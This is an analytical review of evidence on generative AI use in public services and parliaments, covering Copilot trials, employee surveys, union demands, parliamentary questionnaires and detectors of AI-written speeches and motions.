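DWP's users were most confident in Copilot when it dealt with material they already knew, because they could tell whether a summary was right. For instance, 85% rated its meeting notes as good or very good. But they particularly valued summaries for catching up after an absence, which means summaries are most useful to the people least able to check them. The same is true for a committee clerk who uses summaries of submissions she has not read.

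### Managers, colleagues and training

Several of the 19 people DWP interviewed said their manager was the main reason they had applied for a licence. Others became interested when a colleague showed them Copilot at work. One user said two more people had applied after a demonstration because "they wanted to play with it". The Department for Business and Trade heard that people were less likely to use Copilot if their colleagues or line manager were hesitant.

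These accounts fit the idea that colleagues influence use more by showing how useful a tool is than by urging people to use it. But DWP interviewed only licence holders, so it did not hear from anyone who watched a demonstration and decided not to try the tool.

Staff mostly taught themselves to use the AI assistant. At the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), 89% of users learned by exploring the tool, 77% from the department's materials, 61% from colleagues and 56% from the internet. Most interviewees could not remember attending a formal training session, although the department had offered them. They asked for short sessions on a single feature, examples from jobs like theirs and a sheet of ready-made prompts.

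The Department for Business and Trade found that people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, while departmental training sessions made almost no difference. It would be rash to cancel the sessions on that basis, because people who already like a tool spend more time with it, so satisfaction may have led to the self-teaching. Users in both departments complained, however, that the formal training was too general.

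Lack of time was another obstacle. One DWP user, who called most of the working day "frantic", had little time to experiment with Copilot but would have been "gutted" to lose it. Others forgot it was there. Employers that want staff to learn by exploring need to give them time to do it during the working week.

Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade had not read the security guidance, and others confused the licensed Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate chatbot with different protections. People who were unsure of the rules tended to be overcautious and to use the tool less than they could have. This form of disuse has nothing to do with the quality of the output, and clearer guidance could fix it.

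Some of DWP's users also worried that Copilot would eventually replace people, or that they themselves would come to depend on it. The evaluation doesn't report how many users had these worries, or whether the worries grew during the trial.

### How opinions changed over eight weeks

None of the British evaluations questioned the same people before and after they used Copilot. Shoghli and colleagues did so at North Carolina's transport department, which makes their study the main evidence on how opinions change with experience.

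In 2025, 175 of the department's roughly 11,000 employees joined an eight-week pilot. They completed a survey and then a compulsory course of one to two hours before getting access to Copilot. Training continued every week. The rules encouraged low-risk internal work, barred confidential information, and required a person to review every output before using it. In the eighth week, 133 people completed a second survey. Shoghli and colleagues excluded nine who had given the same answer to all 16 questions in either survey, leaving 124.

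| Average score out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Intention to use | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 |

Only the fall in usefulness was statistically significant. Respondents predicted what Copilot would do for them in the first survey and reported what it had done in the second, so the fall measures the difference between their expectations and their experience.

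Intention to use the tool held steady here, although the acceptance models predict that it should fall when people find a tool less useful than they expected. One likely reason is that even the lower usefulness score is well above the neutral 3, so people could be disappointed in the tool and still find it worth using.

The stable average for trust conceals a good deal of movement. Shoghli and colleagues used the first survey to sort people into three groups and then checked which group each person's second set of answers resembled most:

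| Group at the start | People | Became more positive | Stayed | Became less positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 35 | 14 (40%) | 21 (60%) | – |
| Cautiously positive | 70 | 9 (13%) | 53 (76%) | 8 (11%) |
| Champions | 19 | – | 6 (32%) | 13 (68%) |

The 14 skeptics who moved up gained 0.61 points of trust on average. The 11 champions who dropped to the middle group lost an average of 0.64 points, and two other champions became skeptics.

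Skeptics and champions started at opposite ends of the scale, so their answers could only become milder. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how many of the 27 would have given milder answers the second time anyway, so the change is weak evidence that experience corrects pessimists and enthusiasts. The fall in usefulness is more robust because it is an average over everybody and doesn't depend on who started where.

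The changes in what people worried about were larger. These figures combine the results that Shoghli and colleagues give separately for people whose opinion of Copilot declined and for everyone else:

| Concern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 44% |
| Privacy and data | 56% | 23% |
| Jobs and skills | 18% | 44% |
| No concerns | 18% | 39% |

Trust did not rise, even though far fewer people worried about accuracy. This may be partly because two of the four statements about trust concerned critical moments and sensitive data, and the pilot's rules barred staff from using the tool for either.

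People may have worried less because Copilot was more accurate than they had feared, or because they failed to notice its mistakes, as Jones and colleagues' participants did when nobody told them the right answers. Shoghli and colleagues didn't measure Copilot's error rate, so it is unclear whether trust became better calibrated.

The category for jobs and skills includes worries about over-reliance and weaker critical thinking as well as job losses. Concerns of this kind rose most among the 21 people whose opinion of Copilot declined, from one person to ten. The group is small, but the result doesn't fit the idea that people fear for their jobs because the tool works so well. Some may have worried more about having to rely on a tool that had disappointed them, and a promise that nobody will lose their job would do little to reassure them.

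People also used Copilot more selectively than they had expected. Before the pilot, 73% expected to use it for data and charts, but only 43% reported doing so. For presentations the figures were 62% and 34%, but for summarising they were 89% and 92%. The Department for Business and Trade found the same strengths and weaknesses, so staff seem to have judged the tool accurately in this respect.

The trial lasted only eight weeks and training continued throughout, so a survey in the final week can't show whether the champions' disappointment later deepened, or whether people kept reviewing outputs once the weekly reminders stopped. Shoghli and colleagues recommend another survey after six or twelve months, along with records of actual use. The British records also cover too short a period to show long-term changes. At the Department for Business and Trade, daily use peaked at 50% of licence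 holders on 8 October, in the first weeks of the pilot, and averaged 30% on working days. In the cross-government trial, the share using Copilot in Outlook had fallen by 10% from its peak by the end, but the last month included Christmas.

### Rollouts and criticism

Governments have adopted AI tools before better evidence was available. In April 2025, DWP gave all its staff a free version of Copilot that could not access departmental data. Its evaluation of the paid version came out nine months later. The Department for Business and Trade was still assessing value for money when it published its results. The same department's second evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covers another AI tool and appeared about 18 months after that trial ended. Such delays matter because suppliers change their products so often. The Government Digital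 Service noted that Copilot gained new features and its app was renamed during a three-month trial.

The Australian Government's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* includes the supporting data tables, which makes its conclusions easier to check.

The largest rollout is at NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 people reported that it saved 43 minutes a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. If all 505,000 saved that much of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the total would equal the working time of about 48,000 full-time employees. A gain that large should be visible in waiting lists or overtime bills, which would be a far better test than another survey.

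Critics have focused on how much governments rely on productivity estimates. *Measuring up*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions. It also finds that most studies look only at time or money saved, according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*.

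MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made a related complaint in *Rewiring the state* (2026), which lists "hype" among the barriers to digital government. Its example is the claim that digitisation could save £45 billion a year. The government repeated this figure in the press release about the Copilot trials, but the figure did not come from them. The committee argues that such projections damage the government's credibility and demoralise civil servants. North Carolina's champions show on a small scale how high expectations can lead to disappointment.

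Tools with a single purpose may be easier to assess than Copilot, which does many different tasks and so has no single output to time or check. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* looks at Justice Transcribe, an AI transcription tool for probation officers. An evaluator could compare how long officers take to write up an interview with and without such a tool, and check the notes against the recording.

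Even for Copilot, a department could run a much stronger trial at little extra cost. Large organisations rarely give everyone a licence on the same day, so the department could choose at random who gets one first. Surveying both groups and timing their work until the second group gets its licences would give a fair comparison without denying anyone the tool.

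## Surveys and interviews of public employees

Unlike the departmental trials, surveys also reach staff who found an AI tool themselves rather than getting one from their employer. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. It appeared in November 2026, 20 months after the survey.

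Of these employees, 68% had used generative AI at work. More than 70% of those users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read or edit documents. In every profession, direct work with the public was the least common use. A third of the respondents worked in education and a fifth in health. Only 265 worked in "legislation and governance", the category closest to parliamentary staff, and 59% of them had used generative AI.

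### Who answered

Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents earned about £1.20 for seven minutes. People who earn money this way probably use AI more than their coworkers do, and the researchers did not weight the answers to correct for this.

The questionnaire was in English in every country. Esnaashari and colleagues mention minor comprehension problems, but the language probably had a bigger effect on who took part. A Polish official who does paid surveys in English is likely to be younger than most of her colleagues and more at ease with new software. In the EU sample, 41% were under 30, compared with 12% in the UK sample.

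New Zealand ran a census of its public service in the same month, which provides a useful check. More than 44,000 people from 40 agencies took part, according to the Public Service Commission (2025), and its *Public Service Census System Report* gives a response rate of 68.5%. The Commission reports that a third had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey, the lowest figure for any region was the UK's 61%. That survey did not include New Zealand, and the census left out most teachers and nurses, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the groups surveyed.

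Estimates of AI use among public employees in the US differ widely. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports Gallup polling in which 28% said they used AI at least a few times a year in the second quarter of 2024, and 43% in the last quarter of 2025. If growth was steady, the figure in March 2025 was about 36%. Esnaashari and colleagues found 74%, but they also counted people who had tried AI and stopped using it. In Ireland, The Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026) reports that only about a third of workers of all kinds were using AI.

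One other survey produced a similar figure. Euronews (2026) reports that 74% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries use AI, and that 18% think their government uses it very effectively. Google sponsored the survey (ITIF, 2026), and only half of its countries were also in Esnaashari and colleagues' sample.

The survey's definitions are another problem. As Esnaashari and colleagues print them, decision-support AI means systems that support *medical* decisions, and "perceptive AI" means systems that improve the running of a healthcare service, for instance by predicting missed appointments. Yet 67% of the South African sample said they used perceptive AI, and only 25% of the sample worked in health, so at least 42% must have claimed to use a kind of system that, as defined, doesn't exist in their workplace. Respondents are much less likely to have misunderstood the definition of generative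 AI, because it names ChatGPT, so the figures for generative AI deserve more confidence than those for AI in general.

### From 22% to 55% in the UK

Esnaashari and colleagues report that generative AI use in the UK rose from 22% in 2023 to 55%. The 22% figure comes from Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 938 people through the same website for *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector*. They asked about personal use only if the respondent had said that generative AI was in use in their area of work. The later survey also counted people who had stopped using it.

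Across all regions and types of AI, about 85% of those who had ever used AI still did. Applying that share to the UK gives about 47% current users, which is still more than double the 2023 figure.

The 2023 survey covered only health, education, social care and the emergency services, but this explains little of the rise in AI use. With the UK professions in the 2025 survey weighted roughly as in 2023, the share who had used any AI is still about 63%, compared with 33% in November 2023. Both samples probably overstate use, but because they came from the same website, the direction of the change is more reliable than either percentage.

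### Individual use and organisational adoption

Esnaashari and colleagues also asked respondents whether their organisation had adopted AI. In every region, fewer people said yes than had used generative AI themselves. The last column of this table gives the smallest possible share of generative AI users whose organisation, as far as they knew, had not adopted AI. This minimum assumes that everyone who said yes was a user.

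| | Had used generative AI | Organisation had adopted AI | Users without organisational adoption, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% | about 40% |
| US | 70% | 32% | 54% |
| EU | 65% | 19% | 71% |
| UK | 55% | 36% | 35% |

Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that individual workers are driving the spread of AI. This conclusion is strongest for the EU. The Gallup comparison suggests that the online sample may have doubled the true rate of use. If so, about 33% of EU staff had used generative AI, still well above the 19% who said their organisation had adopted AI. In the UK, the same correction would put use at about 28%, below the 36% who reported adoption by their organisation. The UK gap between individual use and organisational adoption may therefore come from the sample, unless people on Prolific also overstated their employers' adoption of AI.

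The two questions also set different standards. Someone who has tried AI once to write an email counts as a user, while "adopted" suggests a decision, a contract and perhaps some training. Respondents may also not know what their employer has decided. The gap doesn't measure shadow AI, since an employer may allow staff to use a public chatbot without adopting one.

The Public Service Association (PSA), a New Zealand union, surveyed public and community service workers. Of those who used AI, 94% had started on their own initiative and 12% had received training (PSA, 2025). Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University, told the NZ Herald that such grassroots use is a good way to discover where AI helps, but that a lack of oversight risks inappropriate or unethical use. An untrained committee clerk could paste a confidential submission into a chatbot without knowing it was against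 the rules.

Organisations have adopted more AI since then. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot the month after Esnaashari and colleagues' fieldwork, and Digital.govt.nz reports that AI projects in New Zealand's agencies more than doubled for the second year in a row. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many European employers have adopted AI by now.

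### Why South Africa stands out

South Africa had the highest rates of use, organisational adoption and optimism. Esnaashari and colleagues attribute part of this lead to the country's unusual sample, in which 52% were under 30 and 51% held supervisory roles.

Age can explain only a small part of the gap in AI use between South Africa and the UK. If use depended only on age, South Africa's younger sample would put it about six percentage points above the UK for AI of any kind, but the actual difference was 30 points. South Africans also used AI more than Britons in the same profession. In education, for example, 94% of South Africans used it, compared with 70% of Britons.

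Some of the rest probably comes from a greater readiness among South Africans to answer yes. Nearly 30% of them said they knew the British government's framework for generative AI, compared with 8% of the British. The answers about perceptive AI suggest the same thing. Employers in South Africa may still have done more to introduce AI. The country ranked high in the Google-sponsored survey but was not an outlier. iAfrica reports that it came fourth of ten countries, with over 60% of its public servants optimistic.

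South Africans made up a quarter of Esnaashari and colleagues' sample. Without them, the share of respondents who had used generative AI falls from 68% to 63%.

### Where the saved time goes

About 80% of users said generative AI had made them more productive, and 67% said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work. But about 30% said it had increased what was expected of them. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that higher demands may absorb the time people save.

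This finding depends heavily on South Africa, where more than half of users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. South Africans were about three in ten of the users but roughly half of those who reported the increase. Users in technology jobs also reported it more often than others. So the effect may appear first where AI is most embedded, or South Africans may have agreed more readily with this statement too. The question also covered only expectations, not what people did with the time they saved. An employee who chose to spend a saved hour answering more letters would have no reason to report higher expectations.

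Britain's Civil Service People Survey drew 343,961 responses in autumn 2025. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share ranged from 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to 6.5% at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service. The Copilot trial's saving of 26 minutes a day would come to more than two hours a week. The two results are compatible because many survey respondents had no Copilot licence, but the trial's average is a poor guide to time savings across the whole civil service.

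### Worries and guidance

More than 70% of Esnaashari and colleagues' respondents worried about the security and privacy of AI systems, and more than half saw bias as a serious concern in their field. Among users, 45% worried about the accuracy of generative AI. The survey had no question about whether users checked the output, and those who worried may not have done so. Many of the other 55% may have been unworried because they used AI only for emails they could check at a glance.

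Findings on trust are also hard to interpret. In a 2023 survey by Bright and colleagues, 61% of British users trusted the outputs of the tools they used. Three years later, O'Sullivan's *Using it, not trusting it* (2026) reported that 130 public sector staff in Scotland gave AI an average of 4.5 out of 10 for trust, although many used it every day. The Scottish staff seem to rely on AI without trusting it. However, the two studies' samples and questions differ too much to show that trust has fallen.

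In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey, more than half of respondents said there was not enough guidance. Only 8% of British respondents had heard of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government, which had come out 14 months earlier. They conclude that guidance exists but does not reach staff.

The 8% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Among Americans, who had no reason to know the framework, 9% said they did. Some people evidently claim to know documents they have never seen, so the true British figure may be close to zero. Also, the framework was written for central government, where only 21% of the British respondents worked, so most of them, such as nurses, were not expected to know it. It would be better to ask staff whether they know the rules of their own workplace.

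A Hoover Institution survey of more than 1,000 public employees in twelve US states found that 51% did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and another 9% said it had none. A survey by the Partnership for Public Service has a stronger sample, with 11,083 federal employees and answers weighted to represent the workforce. Only about a third said their unit was fully or somewhat prepared to use AI tools, according to MeriTalk.

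### Does use make people optimistic?

In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey, 75% of people who had used AI were optimistic about it in their field of work, compared with fewer than 40% of those who had not. The Hoover Institution found a similar divide. Using AI may make people more optimistic about it, or people who are already optimistic may be more likely to try it. Esnaashari and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

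They avoided a common mistake by counting former users of AI as users, so the 75% is not limited to people who liked it enough to continue.

In the 2023 survey, 86% of generative AI users and 72% of non-users were optimistic, a much smaller gap. If use then rose from 22% to 55%, every new user was already an optimist, and nobody changed their mind, optimism among the remaining non-users would fall from 72% to about 51% because so many optimists had left the group. Selection alone can therefore produce a large gap.

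The evidence suggests that optimism leads to use more than use leads to optimism. Overall optimism was about 75% in the UK in 2023 and between 50% and 65% in the regions outside South Africa in 2025, whereas it should have risen as use spread if use created optimism. The questions were not identical, since the first was about public services in general, and news about AI may have made everyone gloomier. But the lack of a rise fits the North Carolina trial, in which eight weeks of use left average trust almost unchanged. Employers therefore have little reason to expect that a licence alone will change the minds of sceptical staff.

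### Managers who use AI and executives who oversee it

Supervisors were more likely than other staff to have used AI (84% versus 68%) and generative AI specifically (77% versus 62%). The mix of countries accounts for only about one point of the 16-point difference in overall AI use, even though South Africa had many supervisors and very high use. Esnaashari and colleagues see supervisors as a natural channel for guidance, because supervisors also know more about the rules.

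Makridis reports a related pattern among US public employees whose organisations have adopted AI. Where managers actively supported AI, 65% of employees used it frequently, compared with 37% where support was low. The gap in the share who used it at all was smaller, at 88% and 78%. Managers' support may therefore matter more for getting people to use AI frequently than for getting them to try it, although keen teams may also make their managers more supportive.

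*The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) examined responsibility for an agency's use of AI, which is different from supervising people who use it. The researchers, from UNSW Canberra and the Australian National University, interviewed 37 senior officials from 22 Australian agencies between November 2024 and January 2025, for an average of 33 minutes each.

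The officials widely agreed that policy work needs a human in the loop, but some doubted that executives could provide the oversight. One non-specialist described suddenly becoming responsible for AI, and expected more senior non-specialists to make "some pretty gnarly decisions". Some officials in charge of their agency's technology admitted that they seldom used generative AI, and others relied on "public sector gossip" to keep up with it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such executives have the causal power to stop a tool but may lack the epistemic access to know when they should.

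The interviews also show why some staff use AI tools their employer has not approved. One official paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used it on a personal iPad because it was useful often enough to be worth the price. Another complained that agencies gave staff Copilot but not ChatGPT or Claude. Staff who had learned to use a better tool at home saw the approved one as a restriction. Blocking a website on work devices does not stop staff from using it on personal ones, and an agency that relies on blocking may no longer know how its staff use AI.

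Several officials worried about the skills that oversight depends on. One feared that staff would defer to AI, thinking "maybe it knows something that I don't". Senior staff had also begun using AI for minutes and first drafts, which juniors used to write and learn from.

Robodebt had made many of the officials cautious. One argued, however, that most of its problems were human and that people had ignored existing duties, which is a reason to doubt that more rules would be enough.

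Hart and colleagues found their interviewees through public information, professional networks and referrals, and chose people who knew about generative AI in policy work. Their interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Executives who ignore AI altogether were unlikely to take part, so executives in general may be less prepared than those interviewed.

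### What the unions want

None of the unions considered here opposes AI outright. Their main demands concern who decides how to introduce it and who benefits from the time it saves.

The FDA, a British civil service union, supported *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026), a report for the Fabian Society think tank. The FDA reports that, of the 2,067 civil servants surveyed, 29% said their employer had consulted them about AI at work, 66% wanted more involvement, and 62% expected AI to improve their department's service to the public. The union's general secretary, Dave Penman, said its members were "not blockers to progress".

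The PCS union, which also represents civil servants, wants more binding commitments. In *The challenge of AI*, its president, Laidlaw (2026), calls for a national agreement that would require consultation before a system is introduced, disclosure of the tools already in use, job guarantees and continuing union oversight. She wants workers to share the gains through better pay or shorter hours, and warns that their work may become more intense instead. Esnaashari and colleagues had raised the same possibility, and fewer than 20% of the users they asked outside South Africa reported higher expectations. Laidlaw wrote 17 months later, after government workforce plans had linked AI to large savings.

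In New Zealand the dispute is about jobs. In *Poll* (2026), the PSA welcomes AI that makes public servants more productive but opposes the government's plan to cut 9,000 posts and use AI to do some of the work. The poll found that 53% of New Zealanders reject the plan, but this figure calls for some caution because the union commissioned the poll and released it at the launch of its campaign to change the government.

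The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) reports a less familiar objection, which Australia's Community and Public Sector Union raised at a federal inquiry in October 2026. Union delegate Ikini Frape argued that routine administrative tasks give the brain a rest during complex work, so removing them could increase burnout. A senior official in Hart and colleagues' study had made much the same point from the employer's side. If an AI tool summarises the simple submissions, a clerk may spend the whole day on difficult ones, and tired reviewers miss more errors.

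Frape also asked who would be responsible for a mistake and how staff could speak up when a system was wrong, as some had tried to do during Robodebt. At a union meeting of about 400 people, 98% voted to pause automated decision-making in complex cases until the government introduced a clear and mandatory framework. Those attending were not representative of the public service, but some of them would have to operate these systems. They were asking for the power to challenge a wrong decision without repercussions, which the EDPS also treats as a condition of effective oversight.

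## Surveys of parliaments and measurements of members' use

Few of the public employees in these surveys worked for a legislature, and the surveys provide almost no information about elected members. The main evidence on parliaments comes from questionnaires that each chamber's administration fills in and from software that checks speeches and documents for signs of AI.

### What 36 chambers reported

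COSAC is a conference of the EU affairs committees of the EU's national parliaments and representatives of the European Parliament. Its questionnaire on AI, which closed in February 2026, received 36 of a possible 37 replies (COSAC, 2026). Seventeen chambers used AI tools from outside suppliers, 12 had built their own, four were considering AI and five had no plans for it. These answers add up to 38, two more than the number of replies, so two chambers must have used both kinds of tool. That makes 27 adopters, or 75% of the chambers that replied.

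Chambers used AI most often for drafting or summarising documents (18 chambers), followed by research (16) and translation (14). Eleven mentioned transcription, but they had to write it in under "other", so the real number may be higher. Only five used AI to analyse legislative proposals.

Thirty-three chambers answered a question about obstacles and risks, though two of them had no opinion:

| Obstacle or risk | Chambers |
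|---|---|
| Accuracy or reliability | 26 |
| Data protection, legal or ethical concerns | 22 |
| Budget | 16 |
| No tools suited to parliaments | 11 |
| Lack of technical expertise | 7 |
| No formal policy, or difficulty adopting one | 7 |
| Resistance to change | 6 |

COSAC did not ask how chambers check AI output, so it is unclear what most administrations do about their main worry. Spain's parliament volunteered that people have to correct AI summaries. Italy's Senate, which uses software to sort mass amendments, warned that members could use AI to obstruct proceedings, a risk specific to legislatures.

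Participants in the IPU's meeting in May 2026 thought capacity held most parliaments back more than money. In COSAC's survey, however, chambers named budgets as an obstacle more than twice as often as expertise. These answers may describe the same problem, since a chamber without money can't hire specialists. It is also easier for an administration to report a lack of money than a lack of skill or a dislike of change. The six chambers that admitted to resistance include the Bundestag, where Albin had worried about staff avoiding AI out of fear.

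The answers about benefits are less reliable. Twenty-five chambers said AI had made work easier and 24 said it had saved time, but some chambers reported benefits they can't have observed. Latvia's parliament reported cost savings although it was only considering AI. Denmark's also reported cost savings, but added that it did not yet know the benefits because its tools were so new.

Members got much less help with AI than staff did. Eighteen chambers had trained only their staff, including the European Parliament, which has its own AI platform. Seven had trained both staff and members, five were planning training, and six had provided none. Ten had a dedicated AI team, and 15 had assigned AI work to an existing department. Of these 25, only 12 listed advising members or committees as a main role.

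### 75% in the EU, 88% worldwide

The IPU's figure of 88% comes from preliminary data for its *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, which in July it still described as upcoming. Oddly, this worldwide figure is higher than one for the EU, where most parliaments are comparatively well funded.

The way COSAC counts chambers explains little of the gap. Counting a country as a user when at least one of its chambers has adopted AI gives 21 of 27 countries, or 78%.

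The definition of use probably matters more. COSAC asked whether a chamber had "developed or adopted" AI tools. Twenty-seven chambers said they had, but 30 described what their tools were for. The Czech lower house, for instance, was only considering adoption but also reported using AI for drafting and research, perhaps because its staff used tools that the chamber had never formally adopted. Counting all 30 as users gives 83%, so a looser question could account for over half of the difference.

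The rest may reflect the later date of the IPU's figure, or which parliaments replied. A parliament with little technology has less reason to complete a survey about it, whereas COSAC received replies from nearly all the parliaments it surveyed. The IPU's announcement omits the wording of its question and the number of replies, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

Both figures count institutions, so a chamber where two clerks are testing a transcription tool counts as much as one that has given everybody Copilot. The five chambers without plans, in Bulgaria, Croatia, Romania and Slovakia, may still have many staff who use chatbots on their own initiative. Croatia's parliament had even trained its staff on AI. According to the IPU's meeting, use in parliaments is often informal and undeclared, so the office that fills in the form may not know about it.

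The largest gap concerns members' use of AI. No chamber told COSAC that it used AI to manage letters and emails from citizens. But members' own offices handle much of that correspondence, and the British Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many MPs use ChatGPT every day to draft replies and speeches. He was describing colleagues, so he may be wrong about how many do this, and a questionnaire to the parliamentary administration would not establish the number.

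### One word in five in Canada

In September 2026 The Economist tried to measure members' use of AI by running their contributions to debates through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It used contributions of more than 100 words from Hansard, the official record. Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members said in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*. Canada had the second-highest rate in a comparison that included Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

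The British figure was about one word in ten, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian version of The Economist's article. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, adds that Australia's rate was similar to Canada's, and that the House of Lords had a higher rate than the Commons. ("Digital asbestos" is Smith's name for AI.)

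Smith describes the Canadian figure as a fifth of all words spoken, but it probably applies only to the longer contributions. Members are more likely to read those from a script, so the share of all words would be lower.

A bigger uncertainty is how often Pangram flags speeches that people wrote themselves. The Canadian Press gives no such false-positive rate. It matters because

share written by AI = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate).

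Suppose Pangram catches 90% of AI text. The true shares would then depend on the false-positive rate as follows:

| False-positive rate | Canada (20% flagged) | Britain (10% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 10% |
| 5% | 18% | 6% |
| 10% | 13% | 0% |

Canada's result would hold even if the detector were fairly inaccurate, but Britain's would not. A low false-positive rate on other kinds of writing would be only partly reassuring, because parliamentary speech is unusual. Smith points out that Canadian members rely heavily on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that backbenchers sometimes read out speeches written by civil servants. A detector might flag such formulaic text as AI-written even when a person wrote it.

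Members also read from scripts before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so anyone could test Pangram by running it on speeches from before that date and counting how many it flags.

### A detector tested on older texts

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) used their own detector to check written documents for AI-generated text. They took 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary texts from before chatbots were common. They had an AI model summarise each text, then had a model write a new one from the summary, which gave them human and AI versions on the same subjects.

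The detector gives every word and pair of words a positive weight if it is more typical of the AI versions and a negative weight if it is more typical of the human versions. For example, "United Kingdom" has a positive weight and "UK" has a negative one. The detector adds up the weights in a text and flags the text if the total is zero or more.

The result does not depend on any single word, which is an advantage over earlier methods. TechRound reports that the Pimlico Journal counted words such as "underscores" and "streamline" in Commons speeches and found a sharp rise after ChatGPT's launch. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out ChatGPT's words because they kept saying "I rise to speak". Such a count can suggest a trend, but members may use any of these phrases without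 AI, and they can delete them once they know what people are looking for.

Suvanto and colleagues applied their detector to newer documents in two ways. They first judged each text as a whole, then judged its paragraphs separately and flagged the text if at least one paragraph looked like AI. Swedish figures are for the parliamentary session that ended in the year shown:

| Year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
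|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The Swedish results, which cover motions (proposals by members of parliament), are the best evidence available on members' use. Before ChatGPT, the detector wrongly flagged one whole motion out of roughly 3,000, so a rise to 6.5% is far too large to be detector error. The true figure for these motions may well be higher, because members can edit AI text until it no longer looks like AI. In one test on a British text, swapping a few synonyms did not fool the detector, but asking an AI model to make the passage sound more human did.

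Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that around 300 Swedish motions in the last session were written with AI help, and that the detector made only one mistake on texts from 2021. The single mistake was in the test on whole texts, but the 300 comes from the test on paragraphs, which wrongly flagged about 1% of older motions. Correcting for this leaves about 250. Suvanto and colleagues also excluded motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which were more than half of the total, so the share of all Swedish motions written with AI help is unknown.

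Sweden's parliament told COSAC that it had no AI team and was still planning training for members and staff, but some members, or people writing for them, had evidently already started using AI.

The British results are much weaker evidence of members' AI use because the texts are written statements, which only ministers can make under a House of Commons standing order. Suvanto and colleagues sometimes call them motions. Chalmers found no significant difference between British and Swedish "parliamentarians", but the British half of that comparison concerns the government. Civil servants probably draft most of these statements, and many civil servants have Copilot, so AI wording in the statements would be unsurprising and is not evidence about backbenchers.

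The numbers are also small. Suvanto and colleagues' percentages imply that the jump to 2.1% in 2026 rests on seven statements out of 330. Edinburgh Napier University, where two of the researchers work, announced that 243 British texts contained AI-assisted content. The same percentages imply that 45 of these texts date from 2021 and 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT's release. The share with a flagged paragraph had already risen from 2.4% to 3.5% between those two years, so something other than AI, such as a change of subject matter, can raise it. The later rise to 15.5% is too big to dismiss, but the share of statements with AI wording is more likely to be around 12%.

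### What wording cannot show

Even a perfect detector could show only that AI produced the words, not who asked for them. If a party office uses a chatbot to write talking points and ten members read them out, ten speeches will contain AI text even if none of the members used AI. This is a particular problem when a newspaper ranks individual members, as The Economist did in Britain, because an error rate that hardly affects a national average can still lead to a false accusation against a member.

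The wording of a speech also does not show who decided what to say. One member might give a chatbot six arguments and ask for a polished speech. Another might ask it what to think about a housing bill and then write the speech by hand. The detector would flag only the first speech, although the AI had far more influence over the second.

AI can affect proceedings without leaving any trace in a speech. During question period in Canada, the Conservative MP Scott Reid could hardly hear himself over a heckler, so he asked an AI tool which of the House's rules the interruption broke in order to report it to the clerk. A text detector would not have caught a mistake in the tool's answer, though the clerk might have.

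Detectors also can't distinguish open use from hidden use. According to openparliament.ca, another Canadian member told the House about photographing an opposition motion and asking AI for an opinion of it, then read out the reply. Everyone present knew where the words came from, but Pangram would count them the same way as an AI-written speech that a member passed off as original.

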